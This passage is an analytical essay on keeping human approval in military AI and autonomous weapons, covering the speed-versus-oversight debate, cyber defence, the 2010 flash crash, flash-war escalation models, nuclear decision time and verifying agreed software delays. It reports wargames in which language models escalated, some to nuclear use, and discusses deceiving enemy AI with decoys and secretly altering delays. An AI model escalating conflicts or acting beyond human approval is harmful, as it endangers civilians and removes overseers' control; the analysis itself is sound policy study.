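Alternatively, people can exercise control earlier, by limiting what the system may attack, where and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which Amoroso and colleagues use as a model, calls for limits on the duration, scope and scale of use, together with supervision and the ability to intervene or switch the weapon off. Feldstein said at the Washington hearing that if commanders set rules that accept a certain level of civilian harm before they use an AI system, the system will operate within those rules, however carefully someone reviews each strike.

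Setting limits in advance has a clear advantage when a person would have only seconds to act. A ship's crew can spend several hours on the rules for a system such as Aegis, consult lawyers and test the settings. Nobody has to react quickly, and the limits still apply if communications fail. Despite the five-second rule in its paper, ARI partly supports this view, because it says the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. It therefore also wants the Pentagon to test and certify AI systems before awarding a contract.

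The weakness of setting limits in advance is that people have to foresee the situations those limits will cover. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also written in advance, and the Tornado happened to fit them. At Minab, a limit that allowed attacks only inside the naval compound would not have protected the school if the map still showed the school within the compound's wall. No one could have written a rule in advance for the panic that Ellison saw in a man's face.

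How well limits can replace a last-minute review depends on how much the scene can change and how many civilians may be in it. For a gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a warship in the open sea, good limits can replace most of the review. For a list of people or buildings in a city, the facts behind an approval may be out of date within days or hours, and there is usually time to check them again. Approvals that expire quickly combine limits with review. If permission to strike a building expires after 24 hours, someone has to look at recent evidence before renewing it, though renewals add to the reviewers' workload and, like any other approval, can come to be given without much thought.

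## Whether the slower side loses

Human approval can catch mistakes, but it takes time, and an enemy that skips it can act sooner. Many military officers and officials therefore oppose slowing automated systems in combat. They argue that the side that decides faster wins and that an enemy may be willing to accept the extra errors, so approval must be removed wherever speed decides the outcome.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has long argued that the US military should use machines to help people make better decisions faster. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) reports his prediction that AI will change the nature of war, and comments that success in battle will increasingly depend on deciding faster with the help of algorithms. Defense One (2021) quotes Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who led the US military's effort to link its sensors and weapons,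 warning about the speed of future enemies. Crall thought an enemy might let machines alone decide when to fire and risk mistakes.

### Boyd's decision cycle

The idea that faster decisions win comes largely from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. He described combat as a cycle of four steps, the OODA loop:

1. Observe what is happening.
2. Orient, which means working out what the observations mean in the light of experience.
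3. Decide what to do.
4. Act, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again.

A side that completes this cycle faster can keep its opponent acting on old information. For example, if a rocket launcher moves every two minutes and the enemy needs three minutes to find it, choose it as a target and strike, the enemy will always hit an empty position. If the enemy shortens its cycle to one minute, it can hit the launcher before the launcher moves.

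General John Murray, who ran the US Army's modernisation command, applied John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop to AI in Warrior Maven's *Gen. Murray, Commanding General of Army Futures Command*. He thought the most valuable military use of AI was to see, decide and act before an adversary does. People who treat the loop purely as a race tend to leave out the importance of orientation. Boyd gave it the most weight, because a commander who misunderstands the situation gains little by acting quickly.

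### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who founded the AI company SparkCognition, extended Boyd's idea in a 2017 article, "On Hyperwar". The article has scenes of autonomous weapons fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine waged future of conflict* (2017). *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from a later book by Husain and Allen, defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the OODA loop. People set broad goals, and machines make the thousands of smaller decisions.

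Husain and Allen expect two advantages besides quick reactions. Software doesn't tire, and an army can copy it cheaply, so machines could make far more decisions than any human staff. They could also coordinate many weapons at once. A small force could then gather at a weak point, attack before help arrives and scatter again, beating a much larger force one part at a time.

Chinese military writers have a similar idea. Kania (2017) reports in *Battlefield Singularity* that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected combat to become too fast for the human mind to follow, a point they called a singularity. Commanders would keep the final authority but no longer take part in each decision. Kania also found that PLA researchers had followed American writing on military AI closely, so the two countries' thinkers agree partly because the Chinese ones were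 repeating American ideas.

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 also did much to increase the PLA's interest. According to Kania, influential strategists took it as proof that AI could help command a war. But the victory is poor evidence that speed matters, since AlphaGo won by choosing better moves in a turn-based game.

Some of the best-known advocates of speed have a commercial interest in it. Allen sat on SparkCognition's board of directors, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, and Axios notes that Work advised the company's government business. Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, published *Agentic Warfare*, which urges the United States to use AI agents to make faster decisions at every level of command. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people without a commercial stake, though they don't make the argument wrong.

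### The Army's simulations of robot swarms

Supporters of the argument often cite simulations that the US Army ran with DARPA under a programme called SESU. Breaking Defense reported on them in November 2020 in *Let Your Robots Off The Leash – Or Lose*, an account of a conference held by Murray's command. The programme simulated a unit of 200 to 300 soldiers with a large number of autonomous drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the simulated robots, which could recognise threats and organise themselves to respond.

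An expert on the programme said that the soldiers constantly wanted to interrupt the robots. To approve a shot, a soldier had to wait for an image of the target, look at it and press a button. The expert called this an eternity for a machine and added, "If we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose."

The article describes no result to support this prediction. It does not state how often the soldiers' side won, how long approvals took or how many times the soldiers interrupted. The conference organisers did not allow reporters to name speakers, which makes the claim harder to follow up. DARPA's *SESU* states only the programme's aims and that it is complete. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* went further and reported that human involvement made units lose to those with less of it, but the Breaking Defense article it cites contains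 no such finding.

The soldiers' reasons for interrupting also matter. If the robots were about to attack the wrong target, the delay prevented a mistake. In a simulation without civilians or friendly troops, every interruption would count only as lost time. To test the claim, the Army could run the same battle with approval times of 0, 5, 20 and 60 seconds, and publish the number of wrong targets attacked as well as the number of wins. DARPA also designed SESU for a small unit facing a much stronger enemy, which probably needs speed more than most forces do.

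One of the conference experts' two other objections to human approval was that radio links can be jammed, which ARI later raised too. This is a stronger objection than the loss of a few seconds, because jamming can delay approval indefinitely. Commanders can reduce the problem by approving a limited task before the link fails.

They also said that people restrict robots to tactics that people can think of. An Army researcher whose team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights advised against expecting AI to behave like a human. However, a tactic that AI discovers in a simulation may work only there. DARPA's manager suspected that some of Falco's success in the AlphaDogfight Trials came from such tactics.

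### How much of the delay is human

Removing approval helps only if approval takes up much of the cycle. In the table, each approval takes 20 seconds, and the other times are illustrative.

| Action | Time without approval | Time with approval | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a network connection | 1 second | 21 seconds | 2,000% |
| Firing at a nearby drone | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 200% |
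| Hitting a vehicle with artillery | 3 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 11% |
| Moving a battalion by road | 10 hours | 10 hours 20 seconds | 0.06% |

Most of the time in the last two rows goes on finding the target, aiming, waiting for the shell to land or driving. Work acknowledged this in a 2017 interview with Joint Force Quarterly, saying that an army needs to achieve effects faster as well as decide faster.

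Travel time also limits the coordinated attacks that Husain and Allen describe. A computer may pick the weak point in a second, but if its drones are 5 km away and fly at 20 m/s, they need more than four minutes to get there. A defender who takes 30 seconds to order reinforcements still has more than three and a half minutes before the drones arrive. Husain and Allen expect robots to need little besides energy and ammunition, which would simplify supply, but someone still has to deliver both.

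The Army has made targeting much faster while keeping human approval. In its Project Convergence exercises, AI found possible targets in satellite images and passed them to artillery in tens of seconds, while the older process took tens of minutes. According to Breaking Defense, Murray emphasised that a person approved every order before it went to the guns. If the process fell from 20 minutes to 30 seconds and approval took 10 of those seconds, removing approval would save 10 seconds on top of the 19.5 minutes already saved.

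Work described this use of automation in *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), where he wanted new technology to "buy back the time" that people need for decisions. A machine that finds the target sooner gives the person longer to consider it, as long as commanders don't fill the extra time by demanding more targets.

AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* reports that Murray gave a swarm of a hundred drones as an example of a hard case. He doubted whether anyone could make 100 separate decisions to fire, and asked whether shooting at unmanned machines needs a human in the loop at all. If the drones fly at 30 m/s and radar detects them 3 km away, they arrive in 100 seconds. At 3 seconds per decision, a person can approve shots at only 33 of them. But a single 10-second approval for the whole swarm leaves 90 seconds for shooting. This works if everything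 in that part of the sky is hostile, so that is the main thing the person has to check.

Rehearsal can also save time without handing over the decision. The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* describes a hypothetical tank platoon that has just destroyed some enemy drones and has to move before artillery hits it. The crews have practised this, so they set off without waiting for radio orders. From then on, their safety depends on how fast the tanks can drive.

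### Faster but worse decisions

Work also asked what the United States would do if its competitors used machines that decided badly but faster. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, repeated the question in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. The answer depends on what a mistake costs. A simple formula for the value of a side's decisions is

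value per minute = r × (p × G − (1 − p) × L)

where r is the number of decisions per minute, p is the share that are right, G is the gain from a right decision and L is the loss from a wrong one. Suppose a machine makes ten decisions a minute and gets 60% right, while a person working with a machine makes two and gets 95% right. With G set to 1, the results are:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Machine alone | Person and machine |
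|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | −34.0 | 0.9 |

The machine does far better than a person when mistakes do little harm, and about as well when a mistake loses as much as a right decision gains. When a mistake loses twice as much as a right decision gains, the machine does harm, and does it faster than a person could.

The formula assumes that both sides keep fighting, but one hit may end a duel. If the machine hits 60% of the time and can fire five times before its opponent fires, it wins about 99% of such duels without being shot at. Its misses only waste ammunition. Speed is therefore most valuable when the target is certain and the only possible error is a miss. If the error is firing at a friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, firing five times quickly is worse than firing once.

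A wrong decision does the most harm when it involves nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Scharre asks whether an AI in his place would have made the same judgement. Nobody can know, and Petrov could have been wrong too. But the Soviet Union would have gained little by responding a few minutes sooner to a real attack, compared with what it would have lost by responding to a false alarm.

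### Baiting a fast system

A system that responds quickly and predictably can also let its opponent choose the response. Suppose a ship has 40 interceptors and automatically fires one at each object that looks like a missile. An enemy sends 30 cheap decoys, followed by 20 real missiles. The ship uses 30 interceptors on the decoys and has 10 left for the missiles. If a person had time to recognise half the decoys, the ship would have 25 left, enough to fire one at each missile.

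Armed forces have planned for this kind of deception for years. Breaking Defense (2019) quotes an American officer who wanted to attack an enemy robot's autonomy as well as the vehicle itself. This could mean hacking or jamming the robot, or showing it things its software misreads.

Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also teaches troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to enemy AI. PLA leaders drill their own teams to notice when their machines are wrong. The PLA evidently expects human checks to be useful even in a war with a lot of AI.

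AI may also make the decoys better. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* summarises a report by the research organisation RAND on software that would direct swarms of autonomous decoys. RAND's researchers think such swarms could make the battlefield harder to understand, even for an army whose AI combines data from every sensor.

People fall for decoys too, so that risk doesn't show that human approval is always better. An enemy that knows people take 20 seconds to approve a shot can also plan around the delay. But an enemy that captures or copies an automated system can test decoys on it thousands of times until one works. This is harder to do with an officer, because the enemy can't copy the officer's judgement.

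### Whether an adversary will drop approval

Crall's warning was about what an enemy might do. Kania found that PLA writers were open to taking people out of the loop, but she thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. Its commanders prefer to centralise decisions and sometimes bypass several levels of command to direct small units themselves. Commanders who don't trust junior officers to make decisions may not trust a program either, though they could also see AI as a way to avoid relying on those officers.

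The evidence was similar seven years later, when CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) quoted Jacob Stokes, a researcher at the think tank, as saying that none of the PLA's weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy enabled by AI. The technology has changed a lot since then, so his assessment is weak evidence of what the PLA could do in late 2026.

A country may also drop its own limits once a war goes badly. Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, points out that the United States objected when German submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, but used the same tactic against Japan after Pearl Harbor. According to Smithsonian magazine, the computer scientist Stuart Russell expects partial human oversight to disappear almost at once under the pressure of war.

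These are good reasons to expect that some army will eventually drop human approval. But its opponents don't have to do the same. If that army's machines attack decoys, civilians or their own side, keeping approval may be an advantage. A force can also build systems that work both with and without approval, as Aegis does, and remove approval for particular tasks where it proves too slow. The force would have to practise both modes beforehand, and having the option would make Russell's worry more pressing.

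Slow decisions in combat and slow adoption of new technology are different problems, though advocates of speed sometimes treat them as the same. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) suggests that America's military edge may depend on how fast it builds, adopts and fields new technology, and uses autonomous drones to examine what will slow that process. Delays in adoption last months or years, so an army can't make up for buying its drones two years late by firing them 20 seconds sooner.

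### Cyber attack and defence

Computer networks currently provide the best evidence that the slower side loses, because neither attacker nor defender has to move anything heavy. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) called Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, so a security team that needed 15 minutes to approve a response would have been too late to protect most of them.

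Officials drew this conclusion long before the current generation of AI. In 2015, Work gave cyber attacks as an example of a problem that a learning machine must solve right away, according to Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Smart People and Smart Machines* reports similar remarks by Steven Walker of DARPA in 2016, after a contest in which programs attacked and defended computers without human help. He expected that cyber attacks would take effect in minutes and seconds and that defence would therefore have to be automatic, but he didn't think people would ever leave the process completely.

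Much of that defence has been automatic for years. Email filters hold back suspicious messages, antivirus programs isolate infected files, and firewalls block traffic that matches a known attack. Some security software can disconnect an infected computer from the network. Nobody approves each of these actions, and in most cases nobody needs to, because errors do little harm and can be reversed. For example, a person can release a wrongly blocked message later. These errors correspond to the top row of the table of losses above.

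Some automatic responses do more harm than others. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker can lock employees out by entering wrong passwords. Disconnecting a computer is a nuisance in an office but could endanger patients if the computer controls a hospital's equipment.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The company later began releasing such updates in stages. If only 1% of the computers had received the update in the first two hours, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 of them. But the other 99% would have to wait two hours longer for protection against a real attack.

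Fixing a flaw in software takes longer than blocking an attack. When a company publishes a repair, called a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. The period of danger is roughly

exposure = time to install the patch − time to build the attack

Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need five days to build an attack, so it is exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, exposure rises to 29 days. If a manager's approval takes one of the 30 days, removing that step saves only a day. Automating testing and scheduling, which take up the other 29 days, would help much more. The owners of computers hit by the Slammer worm had six months to install a patch before it struck.

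Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* reports that after a 2026 wargame, Army officials wanted to speed up work on new AI tools while writing the rules for their use. The Army had not yet decided how much the AI agents defending its networks should do without approval. The rules could reasonably differ by action, so that agents could block a single connection automatically but would need human approval to shut down a system that troops depend on.

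### When the argument holds

The case for removing approval is strong when four conditions all hold: approval takes much of the available time, a late response causes a permanent loss, a wrong response does little harm or is easy to undo, and an opponent can't easily trigger one. The table applies these conditions to different decisions.

| Decision | Time available | Cost of a wrong action | Does the side that requires approval lose? |
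|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a network connection | Seconds or less | Usually small and reversible | Often |
| Firing at a missile close to a ship | Seconds | Small in an empty area, very high near friendly aircraft | Yes, unless the crew has approved automatic fire beforehand |
| Firing at a drone swarm | A minute or two | Small if only drones are in the area | Yes if each shot needs approval, probably not if one approval covers the swarm |
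| Firing in close combat between robots | Seconds | High near civilians or friendly troops | Possibly, but nobody has published a good test |
| Hitting a vehicle with artillery | Minutes | High | Rarely |
| Striking a building | Often hours or days | Very high and irreversible | Very rarely |
| Answering a warning of nuclear attack | Minutes | Catastrophic | Acting on a false warning is the greater danger |

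Missile defence is the clearest case of having little time to react, but even there the conditions can change within an hour. A gun that can safely fire on its own over an empty sea becomes dangerous when the ship's own aircraft return. A rule based on the type of weapon would not account for this change. Russell's proposal, which would allow full autonomy only in a few large systems and ban it in weapons aimed at people, is easier to enforce, but a ship's crew would still have to decide when automatic fire is safe.

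## Escalation between automated systems and agreed delays

A flash war is a conflict in which two automated forces respond to each other faster than either government can intervene. One system makes a mistake, the other treats it as an attack and fires back, and the fighting spreads before anyone works out how it began. No such war has happened. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the comparison and warns that, although the market recovered quickly, the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic.

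Even if neither side can afford to slow its machines alone, both might be safer if they slowed them together.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote it at length and add their own analysis of trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The crash unfolded as follows:

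1. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market.
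3. The high-frequency traders began reselling contracts to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Waiting orders to buy had dropped below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
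6. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The E-mini's price steadied and soon began to recover.

The 9% rule created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 9,000. If they exchanged 200,000, it would try to sell 18,000, even if they were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. CME then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning. The pause probably helped because buy orders could collect before the next trade. Human judgement probably did not cause the recovery, since five seconds gave people very little time to understand what was happening.

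The timing suggests that the pause worked, though prices might have turned without it. The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

People still dispute how much the fund's program was to blame. The data company Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders for immediate execution, but a study found that about half of its orders were of that kind. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty.

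Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the 2010 Flash Crash as on the three days before. They and the slower traders who also bought and resold within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A crash can therefore develop even when fast programs work as usual, so testing each program separately may not reveal the danger.

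### Circuit breakers, speed bumps and batch auctions

A circuit breaker halts automated activity when it crosses a set limit. After the crash, American regulators added halts for individual shares and lowered the limits for the whole market. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists daytime limits at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. In the last hour of the trading day, a move of 3.5% within an hour also pauses trading for two minutes.

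The record of circuit breakers is mixed. In March 2020, as Covid spread, the 7% limit stopped American share trading for 15 minutes on four separate days. On 16 March, one of those days, the market still closed 12% down, because a pause could not remove the bad news. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted individual securities more than 1,200 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Critics thought it had made traders rush to sell before it halted trading.

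A pause seems to work best when the trading itself has caused prices to fall. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee that advised regulators after the 2010 crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

A speed bump is a fixed short delay that applies to every order. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (0.35 ms), mostly by sending them through a coil of about 61 km of optical fibre. The delay protects traders whose waiting orders follow the market price. Suppose the price changes on another exchange, the news takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX, and a fast trader's order takes 150. Without the speed bump, the trader can buy at the old price 50 microseconds before IEX updates it. The delay makes the order arrive after 500 microseconds, 300 microseconds after the update.

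A speed bump can also do harm if some traders avoid it. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of 1 to 3 ms but exempted certain orders. Researchers found that the fastest traders there profited from the change and that trading costs rose across the wider market. IEX handles only a few per cent of American share trading, so its delay has not ended the competition for speed.

Batch auctions go further by removing most of the reward for being slightly faster. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 ms, then executes them all at one price. A trader with a lead of 0.1 ms benefits only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 ms of the interval, or 0.1% of the time. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, who proposed this in 2015, studied brief price differences between the E-mini and a fund that follows the same index. Traders spent heavily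 on speed, and the typical difference lasted 97 ms in 2005 but only 7 ms in 2011, yet the profit from each one hardly changed. This is good evidence that the spending was wasteful, but it doesn't test whether batch auctions would work better overall.

### What does not carry over to war

CME could pause the E-mini for every trader at once, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards. Nobody can pause two armies at once, and a government can't cancel a missile strike. Foreign Policy (2018) made the same objection, that battlefields lack the circuit breakers regulators have installed in markets. Low prices also attract buyers, which naturally slows a crash, whereas an attack usually gives the other side a reason to attack back.

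An army can limit its own automated systems without the enemy's agreement. Defense One (2015) described a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker" who could shut a system down. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law later proposed restricting what military AI may do automatically once the fighting passes a set intensity. An enemy who discovered this threshold could cross it on purpose to trigger the restrictions. The army could reduce this risk by letting its systems continue to shoot down incoming missiles, while requiring human approval to attack the sites that launched them.

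### How an exchange could grow

Two simple programs that react to each other can produce absurd results. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, describes how two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print book from about $50 to more than $23 million in 2011. One program set its price just below its rival's, and the other set its price about 27% above, so each round raised both prices by about 27%.

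A military exchange could grow in the same way:

growth per round = a × b

where a and b are how strongly each side responds, as a multiple of the attack it has just suffered. If both respond with 1.2 times the force, each round is 1.44 times as large as the last, and after ten rounds the attacks are about 38 times as large. If each response takes a second, this takes 20 seconds. If people decide and take ten minutes over each response, it takes more than three hours, which is long enough for the two governments to talk.

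If one side responds with 0.8 times the force used against it and the other with 1.2 times, each round is 0.96 times the last and the exchange slowly dies down. A delay gives people time to stop the escalation, but the force used shrinks only if the responses are weaker. No real army responds by a fixed multiple, so the formula is useful only for separating the effect of speed from that of restraint.

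Travel time limits how fast some conflicts can escalate. Sharkey imagines a faulty Russian tank shooting down an airliner in 2040. NATO's automated weapons respond within ten seconds, and 22 minutes after the accident, tanks are approaching Helsinki and five other capitals. But a tank driving at 70 km/h covers only about 26 km in 22 minutes, and Helsinki is more than 100 km from the Russian border. A flash war is more plausible between computer networks, or between forces already within missile range of each other.

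A single software fault could also start more than one clash. In CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which he wrote in 2016, Paul Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas identical weapons probably share the same flaw. The possible damage depends on how much they fire before someone stops them:

shots = number of weapons × the smaller of (ammunition per weapon) and (firing rate × time to stop it)

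Suppose 200 drones carry four missiles each and fire one every 30 seconds. If operators need a minute to stop them, a fault shared by all the drones leads to about 400 wrong shots. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, the drones fire all 800 missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, operators could stop approving them after the first few mistakes.

Scharre also points out that an armed drone on patrol in a tense period could start the fighting by attacking a radar that would be a legitimate target in wartime, even though nobody had decided to go to war.

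### What the wargames found

Researchers have no real flash wars to study, so they rely heavily on wargames, in which people or programs play out an imagined crisis. The best-known one on this question appears in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, who helped design the game, said in an interview in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it was set in a future in which China was the strongest power in its region. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a crisis escalate just as fast.

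RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. This is risky because a change the opponent doesn't notice deters nobody but still makes an accident more likely.

RAND also expects machines to misinterpret human signals, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. For example, a government might hold its fire for ten minutes as an offer to stop fighting. A program that looks only for military opportunities could treat the pause as a good time to attack.

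RAND calls its study exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. One game can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how likely that is. The designers' assumptions about how the machines would behave may also have shaped the result. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to play the same crisis many times with different teams, giving half of them slower systems.

Other wargames use language models as players. In the turn-based games in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the same model ran all eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated in some games, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. To their surprise, the countries avoided war, although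 they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson conclude that nobody yet knows what makes AI players escalate.

The models in the 2024 experiment are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. More importantly, turn-based games test whether a model escalates, but not the central claim about flash wars, that fast responses leave people no time to intervene.

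*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, acknowledges the lack of historical data on how such weapons affect a crisis, but argues that defence planners have always had to make predictions from limited evidence. That is a fair reason to use wargames to find problems, but their results are still not estimates of risk, and the value of slowing automated responses depends heavily on how large that risk is.

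### A two-player example

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose fast or slow automated forces. If only one is fast, it gains v and the other loses v. If both are fast, neither has an advantage, but with probability p they have an accident that costs each of them L. If both are slow, neither gains or loses anything. With v = 10 and L = 1,000, the average results for A are:

| A's choice | If B is slow | If B is fast and p = 0.5% | If B is fast and p = 2% |
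|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Fast | +10 | −5 | −20 |

When p is 0.5%, the expected loss from an accident, pL, is 5, which is less than v. A and B each do better with fast forces whatever the other chooses. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both choose speed and lose 5 on average, although both would have lost nothing if they had stayed slow.

When p is 2%, pL is 20, which is more than v. If B is fast, A now prefers being slow and losing 10 to being fast and losing 20. But if B is slow, A still prefers to be fast and gain 10. So a greater danger doesn't lead both countries to slow down. Each wants to be the only fast one, as in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

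The country that first convinces its rival that it will stay fast wins. A might announce that its forces will respond automatically, or remove the switch that lets a person stop them. If B does the same, both lose 20 on average. If neither can convince the other, the game has an equilibrium in which each chooses speed with probability v/(pL), or 50%. Both are then fast a quarter of the time, and each again loses 5 on average.

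Underestimating the risk makes this worse. If both governments believe p is 0.5% when it is really 2%, both choose speed and lose 20 on average instead of the 5 they expected. Without reliable evidence about p, a government can easily convince itself that speed is worth the risk.

The example leaves out accidents that a fast system causes on its own, such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. If losses from these accidents averaged more than 10, each country would prefer to be slow whatever the other did, and they would not need an agreement. Otherwise, both would benefit from agreeing to be slow, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

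### Time for a nuclear decision

A long-range nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. Suppose it takes two minutes to detect the launch, five to assess the warning, five to contact the country's leader, and eight to send an order and launch. The leader then has ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the missile lands. A missile from a submarine close to the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, which would leave no time to decide under the same assumptions.

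This time limit applies only if the government plans to launch before the attack arrives. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait and still retaliate. Leaders would therefore gain more time to decide from giving up the option to launch on a warning than from any improvement in computing. In the false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov received five satellite warnings in succession. According to Scientific American, sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered them.

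Other proposals would make a quick launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles so that preparing them takes hours or days. The main objection is that a crisis could start a race to put the warheads back. If one country needs 12 hours and the other 24, the slower one may feel pressure to begin early. Submarines that can survive an early attack reduce the faster country's advantage.

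*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that autonomous forces could speed up a conventional war and leave leaders less time to think carefully, which may make nuclear use more likely. It adds that automation could also give leaders more time, and that more resilient communications would make a command system harder to disrupt. A leader who trusts that orders will get through after an attack has less reason to launch early.

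In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of the US Congress had proposed a law to the same effect in 2023. But the presidents' statement included no way of checking compliance and set no minimum time for a decision, so a leader who had four minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would satisfy it.

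Human control of the final decision may also come too late. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) imagine a flash war that ends with American and Chinese leaders authorising a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. This fictional scenario is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but a ban on automatic nuclear launch would not remove the danger it describes.

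### Verifying a delay

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but a delay in a weapon's software may be a single number. An army could show inspectors that its system waits 30 seconds before firing, then change the 30 to 0 that afternoon and install the new version on every system it owns.

Inspectors could check more if they had the full program, but no army is likely to hand it over. As Sharkey notes, armies must keep their combat algorithms secret to prevent effective countermeasures. Even with the program, inspectors would need to know that the weapons in the field were running the same version.

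Observing real encounters would help a little to verify compliance. If two countries agree on a 30-second delay and one side's system fires after two seconds, the other side can measure that. But a system that has never fired quickly in peacetime may still have a faster setting for war. Records that nobody can secretly alter would also show whether a system had kept to its delay, though usually only after an incident.

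Physical delays are easier to check than delays written in software. IEX creates its delay with a coil of fibre, which anyone who inspects the exchange can measure. The closest military equivalent is distance. If armed drones fly at 50 m/s and must stay 50 km from a border, they need almost 17 minutes to reach it, and the other side can watch for them on radar. Distance delays fast missiles much less, since one travelling at 850 m/s covers 50 km in about a minute.

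Limits on how long a weapon can search also reduce the damage from a mistake. CNAS compares two weapons that home in on radar. HARM, a missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and is useful only against a known or likely target. Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Inspectors could estimate a weapon's endurance from its size, engine and fuel, but not how its software chooses targets.

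Verification does not have to be perfect to make cheating unattractive. In the example with p = 0.5%, suppose two countries expect 100 more encounters. A country that secretly becomes fast gains 10 in each encounter until its rival finds out. After that, both are fast and it loses 5 each time. Cheating for n encounters therefore brings

10n − 5 × (100 − n) = 15n − 500

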